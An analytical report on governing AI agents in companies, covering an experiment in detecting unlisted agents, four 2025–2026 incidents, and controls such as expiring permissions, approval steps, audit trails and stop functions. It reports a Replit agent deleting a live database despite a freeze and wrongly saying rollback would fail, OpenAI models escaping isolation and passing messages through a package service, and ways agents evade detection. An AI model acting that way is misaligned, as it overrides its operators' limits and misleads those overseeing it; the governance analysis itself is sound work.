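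SecureWorld describes research by ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, that did compare organisations' expectations with their actual AI use. Of the organisations studied, 74% were running more AI tools than they had expected. They had guessed that about a third of their staff used AI, but the median was 58%. This is the right kind of comparison for testing the prediction, but it would be much more useful if it covered agents and started from a company's written list instead of a guess.

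The security company UpGuard analysed developers' settings files for their coding agents and found that one in five developers had granted unrestricted permission to delete files, according to SecurityBrief US. Almost 20% of the files let the agent save changes directly to the main code repository, bypassing the peer review that many teams rely on.

### Microsoft counts its own agents

Microsoft had more than 100,000 agents of its own when it announced Agent 365, a product for tracking agents, in late 2025. It later said it could see more than 500,000, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Employees may have built hundreds of thousands of agents in the meantime, or the product may have become better at finding existing ones. The two totals don't distinguish between these explanations or show how many agents the company had previously missed.

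Most of the 500,000 agents were probably idle. Together they produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, so at most 13% of them responded to an employee on an average day. An agent that works in the background, like the one paying refunds, might not be counted in that figure, so an administrator could not safely delete agents just because they sent employees no responses.

Microsoft deletes an individual's agents when that person leaves, and teams have to confirm periodically that they are still responsible for theirs. This would remove the finance analyst's refund agent if she resigned, but not necessarily if she moved to marketing. In August 2026 Microsoft still described its way of managing agents as unfinished and its support for their whole life cycle as evolving, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026). Other companies will probably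 find this harder, because Microsoft has more expertise and better access to its own products than almost any of them.

### An experiment in finding agents

A company can find a commercial coding agent by looking for its name in the list of installed software. A home-made agent is harder to find. If an employee writes a short Python script that gets commands from a language model and runs them, the list will show only Python.

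One alternative is to detect agents by their behaviour. An agent of this kind keeps an encrypted connection to an online service and runs commands on the computer. A script that downloads software packages can do the same, and Canale and Soulis call such a program the agent's "behavioural twin". A detection rule that ignores which service a program connects to has to flag both or neither.

The experiment used one Windows laptop to run 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine ordinary workloads. Every few seconds, the agents contacted real services, mostly AI providers, with an invalid password and ran a harmless command, so they looked like working agents from the outside but cost nothing to run. Three of the ordinary workloads used the same scripts as agents but connected to services with no language model. Most of the others were routine programming jobs.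 Every program ran five times with a standard user's permissions, and counted as detected if a method flagged it in most of the runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, in script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, their own tool | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as well as a common command for installing packages. On a programmer's laptop, such rules would raise frequent false alarms. Agent Detector avoided these false alarms because it also checks the other end of the connection against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It also found the three AI components.

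The perfect score overstates the detector's performance. Canale and Soulis had corrected an earlier version after seeing it wrongly flag one ordinary workload and miss four agents, so these cases are no longer a fair test. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five runs. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when the evidence was fresh.

Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool tells them apart using the computer's temporary record of the names it has looked up. That record lasts between one and five minutes. In a separate test, 12 agents stayed connected for six minutes, and the tool couldn't identify any of their connections after 295 seconds. The tool normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that opens one connection in the morning and keeps it open.

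Agents that connect only now and then are also hard to detect, because a scan can fall between connections. Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between, then scanned it 40 times at random moments. The tool caught it 15 times, or 38%, with a plausible range of 23% to 54%. If an agent behaved this way for only ten minutes a day, an hourly scan would have a one-in-six chance of falling within those ten minutes and a 38% chance of catching the agent if it did, so the chance of detection would be about 6% a day. If the agent and the scan both ran on fixed schedules, the scan could miss it every day.

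The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that ran inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It isn't designed to find agents that run entirely in the cloud. The refund agent, built in Copilot Studio, would leave little or no trace on the analyst's laptop.

### When a weak search makes a list look good

The surveys make it doubtful that most companies have complete lists of their agents, but they don't show how incomplete the lists are. The experiment shows how scanning, which seems the obvious way to find out, could give the wrong answer.

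Imagine a company with 100 agents, of which 80 are on its list. The true share missing is 20%, well above the 10% required for the prediction to hold. A scanner finds all 80 listed agents because they are commercial products with recognisable names, but it finds only about a third of the 20 home-made ones, or seven. The scan therefore shows 87 agents, of which seven, or 8%, are missing from the list. The prediction appears to have failed, even though 20% of the company's agents are still unlisted.

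A fair test has to measure how many agents a detection tool misses as well as count the ones it finds. Canale and Soulis propose running their tool silently on a pilot group of real employees for a few weeks, after informing and consulting staff. This would show how common unapproved agents are among those the tool can detect. The team could also plant a few dozen harmless test agents of different kinds beforehand, without telling whoever runs the tool. If it found only a third of the planted home-made agents, the company would know to treat its count of real home-made agents as far too low.

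## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 in which agents held too much authority

A company could find all its agents and still not know what each one can do. The second prediction is that agents' permissions will outlast the task and the person who granted them. The best test would be an audit like the one of GSA's office bots, because auditors can compare the date a task ended with the date the access ended. Incidents are a weaker test, but they show which permissions did damage, and four from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to examine.

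Incidents of this kind can have three causes. The organisation may not have known that anyone was using the tool. It may have known about the tool but not how much it could access. Or it may have known both but lacked a control that would have prevented the damage.

An incident supports the prediction only if the access was once appropriate and nobody removed it once it was no longer needed. Giving a tool too much access from the start is an ordinary case of excessive permissions.

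### A coding agent deletes a live database

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was trying out the agent. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

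The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, so users presumably had no such mode in July. Masad also wrote that the agent was working in development, where programmers try things out, and had deleted data from production, the live version. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating the development and production databases.

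The agent's access therefore came from the design of Replit's product, and Lemkin accepted it by using the product. He knew about the agent and must have known it could make changes, since he ordered a freeze. But he did not know how to stop it, because telling it to stop did not change what it could do.

Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The agent also wrote an apology saying it had panicked and run commands without authorisation. The apology is poor evidence of what happened, because a language model can write a convincing account of its motives whether or not the account is true, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. An investigator would want the command log instead. Masad promised a postmortem and a refund, according to NDTV.

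A careless programmer with the same access could also have deleted the database, and keeping development separate from live data has long been a standard precaution. But an instruction to freeze changes usually works on programmers because they know they could be fired for ignoring it. Replit's customers relied on the same kind of instruction to restrain an agent that faced no such penalty.

### Amazon's coding tool and the misconfigured role

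In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

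Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the newspaper's report of a second incident entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

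According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools in the outage a coincidence, since the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo's reporter agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that a person had not made this one. Both are right, but it is unclear how likely the outage would have been if the engineer had done the work.

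An engineer might restart a service by hand for a year without noticing that her role also lets her delete the whole environment the service runs in, just as the clerk never notices that she can still approve payments. If she then asks an agent working under her role to fix a fault, the agent could delete the environment and build a new one, which might even look like the most thorough fix. An outage is now much more likely, even though the role's permissions haven't changed.

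A single outage can't confirm this argument. Settling it would require comparing how often agents and people make destructive changes under the same roles. Amazon may well have the records, because it reviews operational failures even when they don't affect customers. Until someone publishes such a comparison, "user error" fairly describes the role but doesn't fully describe the outage.

Whoever configured the role granted the access, probably without intending to, and the engineer passed it on to Kiro. An administrator could presumably have looked up the permissions in the role's settings, but they did not match what people at Amazon believed the role allowed. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports secondhand that significant changes normally needed approval from several people and that the excess permissions let this one through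 without it. Amazon has since begun requiring peer review for access to production, which makes this account more believable.

Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But the number of people who use a tool each week doesn't show what the tool can delete.

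### An application the bank had not approved

On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that someone had handled customer information with an "unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application", according to its parent company's filing to the SEC (CB Financial Services, 2026). The information included names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The SEC requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, and CB Financial Services judged this one material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, even though operations, payments and customers' access to their accounts continued as normal.

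WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes this as the first filing of its kind to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool instead of an outside attack. It says the user was "presumably" an employee who wanted to work more efficiently. CB has not publicly named the application or said how many customers were affected.

The application may not have been an agent. The filing's description would also fit a chatbot into which an employee had pasted customer records. The case is still a useful comparison because it is the only one of the four in which the organisation did not know that anyone was using the tool. If the lawyers' guess is correct, the employee probably had permission to see the records and extended it to the application without asking anyone. The bank had no record of the application's permission because nobody with the authority to grant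 it had done so. The use presumably ended when the bank discovered it, but that could not undo the disclosure of the data.

This incident resembles an employee emailing customer records to a personal account, so a sceptic could call it an ordinary data-handling failure. It is better evidence for the first prediction, that central lists will be incomplete, than for the prediction about permissions.

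### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI has attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance published a first report five days after the theft. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the intruders used an engineer's computer they had already taken over and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems on 20 October. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to take the money.

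Some coverage gives AI a much bigger role than this. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes how malware infected an engineer's computer in June while he was trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the intruders had already learned who worked on the wallet team. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) is more careful, noting that the company's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

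Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a position between these. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the intruders' use of the victim's own AI was new, but every other step was conventional and needed no AI model. He lists "an over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional failures, so he attributes much of the loss to an ordinary access fault.

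These accounts don't make clear what the tool was supposed to do or which systems it could reach. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, gave a partial explanation on 28 November, saying the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). That article is about employees' access to sensitive information. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), relying on another outlet, reports that she said overly broad access granted during the rollout of internal AI tools might have contributed to the theft. It adds that the final technical cause is not yet known.

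If that is right, people at Binance granted the access on purpose, to help the company adopt AI quickly. It is not known whether anyone kept a list of the permissions they loosened. Binance had followed a strict policy of keeping departments separate since an earlier breach in 2019, so the looser permissions were exceptions to a rule still officially in force. Binance is now restricting employees to the information their jobs require and has invited three outside security companies to audit it.

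Nothing stopped the first withdrawals, and within four minutes the thieves had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, roughly 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, though frozen assets still have to be returned.

### Sorting the four by cause

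The table applies the four oversight questions to each incident.

| Incident | Did the organisation know about the tool? | Did it know what the tool could do? | Main question without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Yes | Broadly | How to stop it |
| Amazon's Kiro | Yes | No | What it could do |
| Community Bank | No | No | Whether it existed |
| Binance's internal tool | Yes | Probably not in full | What it could do |

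The most common cause, a known tool with permissions that the organisation did not fully understand, accounts for only two of the four incidents, and counting Binance as one of them is a judgement. If Binance's managers knew how far they had loosened access and accepted the risk, the case belongs with Replit's, where a control was missing. The causes would then be almost evenly spread.

The safer conclusion is that three of the four organisations knew about the tool. An inventory that gave only each tool's name and owner would have included all three and prevented none of the incidents. Unclear responsibility was also less of a problem than the historical cases suggest. Lemkin was running his own project, and an identifiable engineer was using Kiro. Both were still surprised by what happened, which suggests that a named owner offers little protection if that owner misunderstands the tool's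 permissions.

Ordinary access faults explain much of what went wrong in these incidents. Replit's main repair was to separate two databases, Amazon's was to add a second reviewer, and Binance's is to take back access that people didn't need. A security manager could have recommended all of these in 2005. This is evidence against the claim that agents fail in wholly new ways, but the prediction about losing oversight doesn't depend on that claim. An organisation that has misconfigured a role does not know what the role's users can do, whether those users are people or programs.

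Amazon and Binance were both pressing their staff to use AI when the incidents happened. A tool that keeps running into access restrictions is frustrating, so a manager with an adoption target has a reason to relax them. Binance's co-chief executive has more or less described this. There is no such evidence at Amazon, where the role could have been too broad for years. Most large companies were promoting AI in this period, so we would expect to find such pressure in roughly two of the four cases even if it made no difference.

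### How an incident becomes public

The four incidents became public for reasons that had little to do with how typical they were. The Binance theft was too large to hide. Lemkin was posting about his experiment on social media, and the program's apology made the story more newsworthy. CB had a legal duty to report. Amazon's outage reached the newspapers because employees talked about it. The company had received no customer inquiries and would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

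There are probably many more incidents like Amazon's. About 270 respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey reported an agent incident in the past year. Even if most of those incidents were trivial, four famous ones are not a representative sample of them.

The selection also affects which causes we see. If the finance analyst's forgotten refund agent paid out too much, the records would show her login, and the company might well blame her carelessness. Because incidents caused by unknown agents can be misattributed in this way, finding an unknown tool in only one of the four incidents is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Selection can also exaggerate the danger of agents, since an engineer who deletes a cloud environment by hand is unlikely to make the news. Published incidents therefore can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace.

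### Too much access, or access kept too long

None of the four incidents clearly shows a permission outlasting its purpose. Replit's agent should never have had access to live data. The freeze weakly fits the prediction, because the agent kept its permission after Lemkin withdrew his approval, but he had withdrawn it only temporarily. Amazon has not disclosed when the engineer's role became too broad. The excess access could have been left over from an earlier project or granted by mistake that week. Community Bank never granted its application any access.

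Of these incidents, the Binance theft comes closest to showing access that outlived its purpose. Binance loosened permissions for its AI push and was still tightening them a month after the theft. But the push may not have ended by October, in which case the permissions were excessive but not out of date. Microsoft's forgotten test application, which hackers used to reach employees' email, is a much clearer example, though it was not an agent.

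The incidents therefore support a weaker claim, that agents often have more access than anyone intended. They provide almost no evidence about the prediction itself, partly because the tools were so new. Amazon had introduced Kiro only five months before the outage, Lemkin's experiment lasted 12 days, and Binance loosened its permissions in the same year as the theft. By contrast, GSA's leftover access came to light only after its bot programme had been running for more than four years. Few companies have retired many agents yet, so they have had less opportunity to forget to revoke their access.

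Binance's outside audits could provide better evidence within a year or so if the auditors find out when the company loosened each permission, for what work, and how long the permission stayed loose after that work ended.

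## Which earlier controls carry over to agents

After their incidents, Replit, Amazon and Binance all turned to familiar controls. These should work on agents too, though most of the evidence for them comes from software that followed fixed rules. The finance analyst's refund agent is a useful test case because she built it without any of these controls.

The controls are also relevant to the three remaining predictions: complete records depend on an outsider asking for them, bans hide use more than they end it, and controls that a system enforces hold better than those that rely on paperwork.

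### An inventory with a named owner

GSA had a list of its office bots, but the security plans for the systems those bots used often left them out. A list is therefore much more useful if it links each agent to its accounts and permissions. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose that smaller companies keep a register naming a business owner and a technical owner for each agent. Each agent would also have a one-page charter stating what it may do, what it must not do and how to shut it down. They collected no new data, and they say their framework still needs to be validated through case studies or interviews.

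The refund agent's charter might allow refunds of up to $500, forbid changes to customers' bank details, and name the head of refunds as the owner. Naming a post as well as a person would have helped when the analyst moved to marketing, because the next head of refunds would have inherited the agent. But the charter only describes these limits, so the agent can still change bank details if its login allows it.

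Registers seem to lag well behind the spread of AI tools. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that, in data from Reco's monitoring platform, organisations had authorised 79% of their cloud applications, but 80% of their AI tools were ungoverned. The AI figure includes browser extensions and MCP servers, so a tool that one person tried once may count as much as one that a whole department uses. Still, the gap is large and suggests that companies eventually caught up with cloud services.

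At OpenAI, the list is partly a by-product of running the software. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job that gets model output in the company's research infrastructure. If the system goes down, the output stops. A job that was never connected would presumably get no output either, so the list doesn't depend on researchers remembering to fill in a form. An ordinary company could get some of the same benefit by sending all its agents' model requests through one company gateway, although employees could still get around it in the ways Canale and Soulis describe.

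### A separate login for each agent

When several GSA bots shared a machine account, it was harder to tell which bot had done what. Koch and Wellbrock want each working agent to have its own identity rather than run through a shared account or permanently under a person's name. If the refund agent had its own login, an auditor could see which refunds it had posted, and an administrator could disable that login without disabling the one the analyst needs for her new job. Microsoft's sales order agent already has its own identity, but most organisations in the Aembit survey had not given their agents separate identities.

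Separate logins also mean more accounts to manage. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the number of machine identities in companies at more than 80 for every human one. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees has at least 80,000. A quarterly access review at one minute per account would take administrators more than 1,300 hours, or nearly three people's full-time work, and a minute is rarely long enough to find out what an account is for.

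Companies need a further record when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the refund agent sends foreign-language emails to a translation agent, which then reads customers' order histories. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model in which the company records every handover as a separate relationship that software can verify. An investigator could then trace the translation agent's access back to the person who first authorised the work.

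### Narrow permissions that expire

An expiry date on permissions would have ended the access that GSA's developers kept to its retired bots. The strictest version, which Kurtz and Krawiecka call just-in-time provisioning, is a permission that lasts only as long as one task.

This would limit how much damage the refund agent could do at any one moment, but it would not necessarily retire the agent. If the software issues a new short-lived permission for every refund email, a forgotten agent can keep paying refunds for years. The agent's overall authority therefore needs to expire too, for example after 90 days, unless its current owner renews it. The first renewal reminder might reach the analyst in marketing, who would at least know that she no longer handled refunds.

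A busy team may decide to renew everything automatically, which would bring the problem back. If a renewal is late, the agent stops and customers wait for their refunds. That seems tolerable, but a company might reasonably choose a longer period between renewals for an agent that keeps a factory supplied with parts. There is little evidence yet about how companies handle these choices.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

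An ERP system can stop the clerk who creates a supplier from approving payments to it. For agents, Koch and Wellbrock suggest a "prepare-and-approve" arrangement, where the agent prepares a booking or an email and a person confirms it. They consider high-value payments without human approval an unsuitable starting point for a company. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes an agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but cannot send the instruction without the required approval.

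The approver needs a separate login and preferably separate information. A second agent with its own login meets the first requirement, but if it reads the same customer email, a false story that fooled the first agent may fool the second. It is better to check the warehouse records for the returned goods, because the customer did not write those records.

Another weakness of human approval is that people can't keep up, as the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment showed. If agents produce far more work than people can read, other models will have to do much of the checking.

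OpenAI already runs several automated checks before humans respond. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. The expanded monitoring that OpenAI announced in August uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the same ratio applied to a small company that spends $200 a month running its refund agent, it would pay about $40 more a month for monitoring.

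Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and ten of them are wrong. A checking model catches nine of the ten and also flags 2% of the good refunds, or about 20. The reviewer then reads about 29 cases instead of 1,000, and one bad refund gets through. However, about two-thirds of the flagged cases are false alarms, so the reviewer could still get into the habit of approving everything. The team could check for this by planting a few bad refunds each week and counting how many the reviewer stops.

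The volume of work is a good reason to use models as checkers, but a weaker reason to remove people from large or irreversible decisions. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and colleagues on companies that had advanced experimental agents but did not deploy them because they could not verify the output. In many settings, human review was still the only check the companies trusted.

### A protected audit trail

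Birmingham City Council could not recover entries that its Oracle system had never recorded. An agent's records need to cover more than the transaction, because the reasons for a refund may be in an old email or a policy document that has since changed. *CAGE-1* calls for records of the agent's identity, the sources it retrieved, the policy decisions, the tool calls and the approvals, linked and stored so that tampering can be detected. Neither the refund agent nor the analyst should be able to edit them.

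Sure points out that a log can prove what happened without proving that any control would have prevented a bad action. The proposed remedy is to replay the action under changed conditions. An auditor could take a refund that the agent paid in March, withdraw the agent's permission in a test copy of the ERP system, and submit the same refund again. If the system pays it, the permission check does not work, even if the log is complete and accurate.

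### Limits and a stop function outside the agent

Automatic limits on orders worked well at the trading firms that the FCA reviewed. The ERP system could similarly reject any refund above $500 from the refund agent and stop the agent's refunds once they total $5,000 in a day. These limits would hold even if a customer's email tricked the agent.

Suppose the agent malfunctions and pays $500 every ten seconds, or $3,000 a minute. If the company has no daily limit and takes two and a half hours to stop it, the agent pays out $450,000. If someone notices at once and can halt it within 35 seconds, the loss is about $1,750. A fast stop function is therefore valuable only if the company also notices the malfunction quickly. The daily limit holds the loss to $5,000 even if nobody notices.

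The two and a half hours and the 35 seconds both come from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI uses its own agents heavily, and once had 10,000 of them work together on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company controls models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes in detail the document and two incidents that led to it.

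In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate from one another, but they left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through it. A list of approved systems would have included that service, and a log of one agent's files might have looked ordinary.

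The July incident is evidence against a strong version of the prediction about system-enforced controls, because the controls in that incident failed. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and now puts several barriers and monitors around them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced stronger monitoring. The Next Web reports that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run would stop if staff could not clear the alert in that time. On 20 September, an agent used a flaw in the training environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. If the 30-minute rule covered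 this job, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. It now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This addresses the delay in September better than a faster stop button would, because it removes the human decision that took so long.

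OpenAI also has a fast stop button, Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a particular program.

OpenAI requires a new model to pass a safety review before employees can use it in their ordinary work. At that stage the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, so the company relies less on isolation. It tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex, its coding agent. Employees who use Codex generally have to turn on a feature that checks risky operations and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools.

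This is a company's description of its own controls, so it is weaker evidence than the inspector general's audit of GSA. Most companies can't halt the model itself because they rent it from a supplier, but they can disable an agent's login or block its access to the ERP system, which is enough to stop it from paying refunds.

The table applies the controls so far to the refund agent.

| Control | What it would have changed | What could still go wrong |
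|---|---|---|
| Inventory with a named owner | The next head of refunds inherits the agent | The login allows more than the charter |
| Separate login | The agent's refunds appear under its own name | Nobody has time to review the extra account |
| Expiring permissions | The agent stops unless its owner renews it | The team automates the renewal |
| Separate approval | Someone else checks large refunds | The reviewer approves everything |
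| Protected audit trail | An auditor can see why the agent paid | The bad refund has already gone out |
| Limits and a stop function | The agent cannot pay more than $5,000 a day | Small mistakes continue below the limit |

### Who requires the records

Few outsiders currently demand good records of an agent like this one. The 2026 US bank guidance on model risk excludes agentic AI, so even banks face no such demand from it. NIST has a project on the identity and authorisation of agents, which Kurtz and Krawiecka take as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. But a standard is different from an annual audit, and NIST was still asking basic questions about permissions in the project's consultation paper. Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary.

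The EU AI Act goes further for the uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. An organisation using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Paying refunds would not normally count as high-risk. Kurtz and Krawiecka, writing in April 2026, gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the main high-risk requirements would take effect. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay many of them, in some cases until December 2027, so companies may not have had to keep these records since August 2026.

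AI companies face more direct demands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with a California law on frontier AI and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This fits the prediction, since the legal requirements led to a public document. But OpenAI already had an internal framework, and it says some of its practices go beyond the law.

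The much more detailed account in November followed the July incident, so a bad enough scare may sometimes have the same effect as an outside demand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, produced their own reports on the July incident. Those reports are a valuable check on one event, but it is much too early to test the prediction, which is about whether the records stay complete once the scare has passed.

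### Bans and the 89% claim

Roughly one in four organisations initially banned generative AI, according to research cited in DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22*. Security companies often argue that bans fail and approved tools work. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece by an employee of the company Resilience, gives a figure to support each claim.

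In a Software AG survey, 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban, so a ban would leave a lot of hidden use. But if the other 54% would stop, more people would stop than continue, which would count against the prediction. The survey asked about intentions, and some employees may have given the answer they thought their employer wanted, so the true share who would continue could easily be more than half.

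The article reports that unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its ban with approved tools. It does not name the healthcare system, cite a study, or give a starting number or period, so the claim rests on an anecdote about one organisation. If staff were secretly using a chatbot and the organisation then approved it, unauthorised use would also fall sharply even if nobody changed their behaviour. This might still be a good outcome, because the organisation could now see the use and set rules for it, but it would not show that people had given up risky habits.

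Aona, which sells software for controlling AI use, reports a similarly large fall at an unnamed healthcare organisation in Australia. Prompts sent to AI tools other than Microsoft Copilot, the approved one, fell 92.8%, from 446 to 32, in the 30 days after the organisation turned on Aona's controls. Staff already had Copilot, but Aona says the organisation could not enforce its use. The fall came after the organisation blocked unwanted platforms and added checks on what employees could submit, so supplying an approved tool was clearly not enough in this case. Aona's software runs as a browser extension, so it presumably would not detect prompts sent from an employee's personal phone.

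Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports a smaller difference, with front-line workers at organisations with mature AI governance 30% less likely to use unapproved AI at least once a week. This compares different organisations, and those with mature governance may also have had better tools or more cautious staff. I would treat 30% as a more realistic guide than 89%, though neither figure isolates the effect of supplying an approved tool.

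This evidence covers AI tools in general, mostly chatbots. Agents are easier to block, so the prediction about bans now looks too broad. It seems to hold only for bans that aren't enforced.

### Approval queues

Every control so far gives the analyst another reason not to disclose her agent. She built it in an afternoon, and if registering it means waiting three weeks for a login and a security review, she may keep running it under her own login. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* attributes much of the unapproved AI use in health systems to slow official deployment. In a survey commissioned by Wolters Kluwer (2026), 45% of the healthcare providers who had used unapproved tools did so mainly to work faster, and 24% mainly wanted better functions than the approved tools had.

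This is a serious objection to heavy paperwork, and GSA's experience supports it, since its managers called many of their own rules unrealistic. The objection is weaker against limits and separate logins, which a company can set up once and reuse. The IT department could offer a ready-made refund agent with its own login, a $500 limit and a log, and let the finance team start using it the same day. The analyst would have her mornings free again without writing a security plan. The ready-made agent also has to be good, as the 24% show, or she will prefer the one she built.

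A company can also vary the wait for approval according to what an agent can do. Koch and Wellbrock distinguish agents that only read and draft, agents that prepare actions for a person to approve, and agents that handle standard cases alone and pass on the exceptions. The first kind could be approved almost immediately, while an agent that pays customers by itself would need a proper review. Some people will be tempted to describe an agent that makes payments as one that only reads, to avoid the longer wait. The company can give every agent in the fast queue a read-only login, so that a misdescribed agent can't post a refund.
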